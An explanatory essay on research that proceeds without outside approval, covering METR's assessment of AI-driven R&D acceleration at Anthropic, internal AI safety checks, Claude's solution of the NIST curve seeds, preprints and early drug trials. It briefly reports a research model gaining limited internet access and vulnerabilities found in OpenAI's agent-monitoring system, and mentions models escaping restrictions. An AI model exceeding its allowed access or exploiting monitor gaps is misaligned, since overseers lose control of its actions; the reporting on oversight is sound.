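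Relying on another regulator's assessment helps the countries that review a product later much more than the one that reviews it first. About 70% of new medicines are first approved in the United States, so the FDA would still have to do most of the original reviews. It could share that work more evenly by accepting other regulators' assessments, but American companies would then benefit only if they sought approval abroad first.

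## Which research can go ahead without outside approval?

An AI company can turn an idea into a better model without asking outsiders for money or permission. Mathematicians, programmers and many scientists can use a result before a journal has reviewed it. Drug developers need regulatory approval, although they can start trials in a country that makes this easier. A review stage limits progress only if researchers can't skip it and must wait for the decision before taking their next step.

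### AI research inside companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays for its own research and can use a new training method the day it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff inside the company for eleven weeks until late October 2026. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of analysing the data give figures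 from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

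Even without outside review, research has to wait for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the pace of progress. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each accounts for half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

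Testing those methods also takes computing power. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of research rises with the square root of the work done, and tripling the speed takes nine times as much work. Her rough final estimate is ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have reported informally. On these figures, researchers who work ten times faster only double the pace of progress, even without delays from journals or regulators.

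### How the companies check themselves

AI companies have internal checks that can stop research. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. The company still regards full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

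These checks assess whether a model is safe to train or use. They are not peer review of the research behind it. The company can test that research by seeing whether the next model does better. The company also sets the safety standard and judges whether it has met it, which can be awkward in close cases.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put its central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed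 the early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Outside assessors can help with this without delaying the research, since they work while it continues. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

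But the assessors depend on the company's cooperation, whereas a drug company can't expect FDA approval if it withholds its main trial results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

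### The elliptic-curve seeds

Some results need very little trust in whoever produced them. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic published the answer to a 25-year-old cryptography question on its own website, and an independent engineer confirmed it the same day.

Much of the internet relies on elliptic curves, mathematical objects used to sign messages and keep them private. A US standard adopted in 2000 lists particular curves, each derived from a starting number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness. Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) notes that there was some reason for this suspicion, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different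 cryptographic tool.

The best available story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke phrase and then forgotten it. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this story, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock.

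Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. In Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, he describes rewriting the method in another programming language to check it. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, it works like this:

1. Start the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Take the output 20 bytes at a time and treat each block as a possible seed.
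3. Reject any block that does not produce a valid curve.

The 1,842nd block is the published seed for P-256. A 20-byte number has more than 10⁴⁸ possible values, so a wrong method would essentially never produce the right one by luck. Valsorda did not have to understand how Claude found the method, or believe anything Anthropic told him.

The method produces about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency left the others out. But even if it could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable seeds, it would have had only about a billion options. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness in the curves would have used about a trillion times as many.

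Checking was quick because the correct answer was already public, the method was short, and a computer running it gets the same output every time. Formal proofs are similarly quick to check, but most laboratory findings are not. If a group reports that a compound halves kidney scarring in mice, another laboratory needs the compound, the animals and several months to repeat the work. Even if the effect is real, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it will miss it one time in five, so a failed repeat doesn't prove the finding wrong.

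Some cryptographic results also take longer to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents improved attacks on two algorithms, one of them a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Experts had missed these weaknesses during years of review, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. When an attack takes too much computation to run in full, other experts have to follow the argument or test the attack on a smaller version of the algorithm.

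### Building on work that no journal has reviewed

In some fields, researchers stopped waiting for journals long before generative AI. *Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics* (Gentil-Beccot, Mele and Brooks, 2009) analysed physicists' clicks in the field's main digital library and found that they seldom read journals, preferring preprints. Economists use working papers in much the same way. In machine learning, people can try a new method as soon as its authors post the code, months before a conference decides whether to accept the paper.

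Medicine has been more cautious, but during the pandemic doctors had to choose between acting on early results and waiting for publication. In June 2020 the researchers running Britain's RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among Covid-19 patients on ventilators. The health service adopted it the same day. The journal article appeared a month later, and more patients would have died if doctors had waited for it.

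A single bad preprint can distort work that looks much more reliable. Hopes that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, could treat COVID-19 rested partly on a preprint reporting a large fall in deaths. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021, after about eight months online, over serious doubts about the data. By then other researchers had included it in reviews that combined several trials. When they removed it and other suspect studies, the apparent benefit largely disappeared.

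Errors on this scale seem to be unusual. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared the abstracts of early-2020 preprints with their published journal versions. The conclusions changed in 17.2% of Covid-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, but most changes did not alter the main message. The comparison leaves out preprints that no journal accepted, which are probably the least reliable. It also predates the surge in fluent AI-written papers.

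Peer review also does not reliably catch invented data. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates in Covid-19 patients, and the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Within days, outside researchers noticed that the hospital data made little sense. The journal retracted the paper within two weeks because its authors could no longer vouch for the data. The reviewers had missed the problem, and few papers attract so much attention from other researchers.

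### Early trials in Australia and China

A drug company can't skip legal permission to test a compound in people, but each country sets its own rules.

| Country | Who must agree to a first trial | Regulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ethics board and FDA | 30 days |
| Australia | Usually only an ethics committee, though the company must notify the regulator | None in most cases |
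| China | Ethics committee and regulator | 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs |

An Australian ethics committee often takes four to eight weeks, and 60 working days is about twelve weeks, so neither country has an obvious advantage in approval time. The savings come mostly from other steps. A company that runs its trial in Australia can delay preparing the full application the FDA would want, and a small company can get a tax refund of up to 43.5% of its eligible research spending. On a trial costing A$2 million, that is up to A$870,000.

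Doctors at China's large hospitals can run early studies of some treatments, including experimental cell therapies, with their hospital's approval and without the drug regulator's. These studies let a company see whether a treatment shows promise before paying for a formal trial. The hospitals can also recruit patients quickly and cheaply.

None of this gives a company permission to sell the drug in the United States or the EU. The FDA accepts foreign trials if researchers ran them properly and it can inspect the data. But a company that relies on foreign data alone must show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2022 the agency refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent, because the main trial had taken place only in China. It asked for a new trial in several countries. The EU requires foreign trials to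 meet ethical and scientific standards equivalent to its own.

Starting abroad therefore shortens only part of the process. The Washington Examiner's *Fifty years of modern biotech, and an appetite for change* (2026) cites an average of 239 days to set up a children's trial and enrol the first patient. Halving that would save about four months, a small part of the decade or so that trials and review take. Developers who run several small trials to refine a drug would gain more, because they would save time on each.

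The article calls for policies that bring phase 1 trials back to the United States. One of its two writers is an executive at IQVIA, which would probably benefit from more American trials. But the public also has an interest in keeping early trials in the country, because if they move away, American patients and doctors get less access to new treatments, and US regulators have less say over the risks volunteers take.

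### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose a preprint reports a treatment that would save 100 lives a month if it works. If it doesn't, its side effects would kill 20 people a month for a year before anyone noticed, 240 in all. Suppose also that peer review takes a month and catches half of wrong results.

If 90% of such preprints are right, waiting for review causes an average of 90 deaths and prevents 12, so doctors should act at once. If only half are right, waiting causes 50 deaths and prevents 60. Many weak AI-written papers could therefore make review more valuable just as it became slower. Doctors could also reduce the deaths caused by waiting if they sent reviewers the few results that would save the most lives first.

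The delay can be serious for patients. The Washington Examiner article notes that for people with colorectal cancer, the risk of death rises with every four weeks that treatment is delayed. But letting a drug onto the market early can weaken the pressure to finish testing it. The article cites a 2022 analysis of fast-track approvals in which 42% of the follow-up studies meant to confirm a benefit started more than a year late or not at all.

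Secrecy causes a different problem from skipping peer review. Anyone can read a preprint and look for mistakes, as people eventually did with ivermectin. Only a few people have seen the evidence behind METR's main conclusions, so everyone else has to rely on those few people's judgement. Anthropic may be right that publishing the evidence would help competitors, but withholding it also leaves governments and the public less able to judge how fast the technology is moving.

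Most cryptographers trusted the NSA's curves, but suspicion persisted for a quarter of a century, mainly among non-specialists. Robinson (2026) argues in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubts weaken confidence in systems that protect much of the web. A short note in 2000 about the random number generator would probably have prevented much of this distrust.

How easily people can undo a mistake also matters. An AI company can drop a training method that doesn't work, and a mathematician can withdraw a paper with a sign error, but a volunteer harmed in a badly designed trial may never recover. Unreviewed AI research is harder to classify, because a failed experiment may waste only computing time, while a model that escapes its restrictions could harm people who never agreed to take part.
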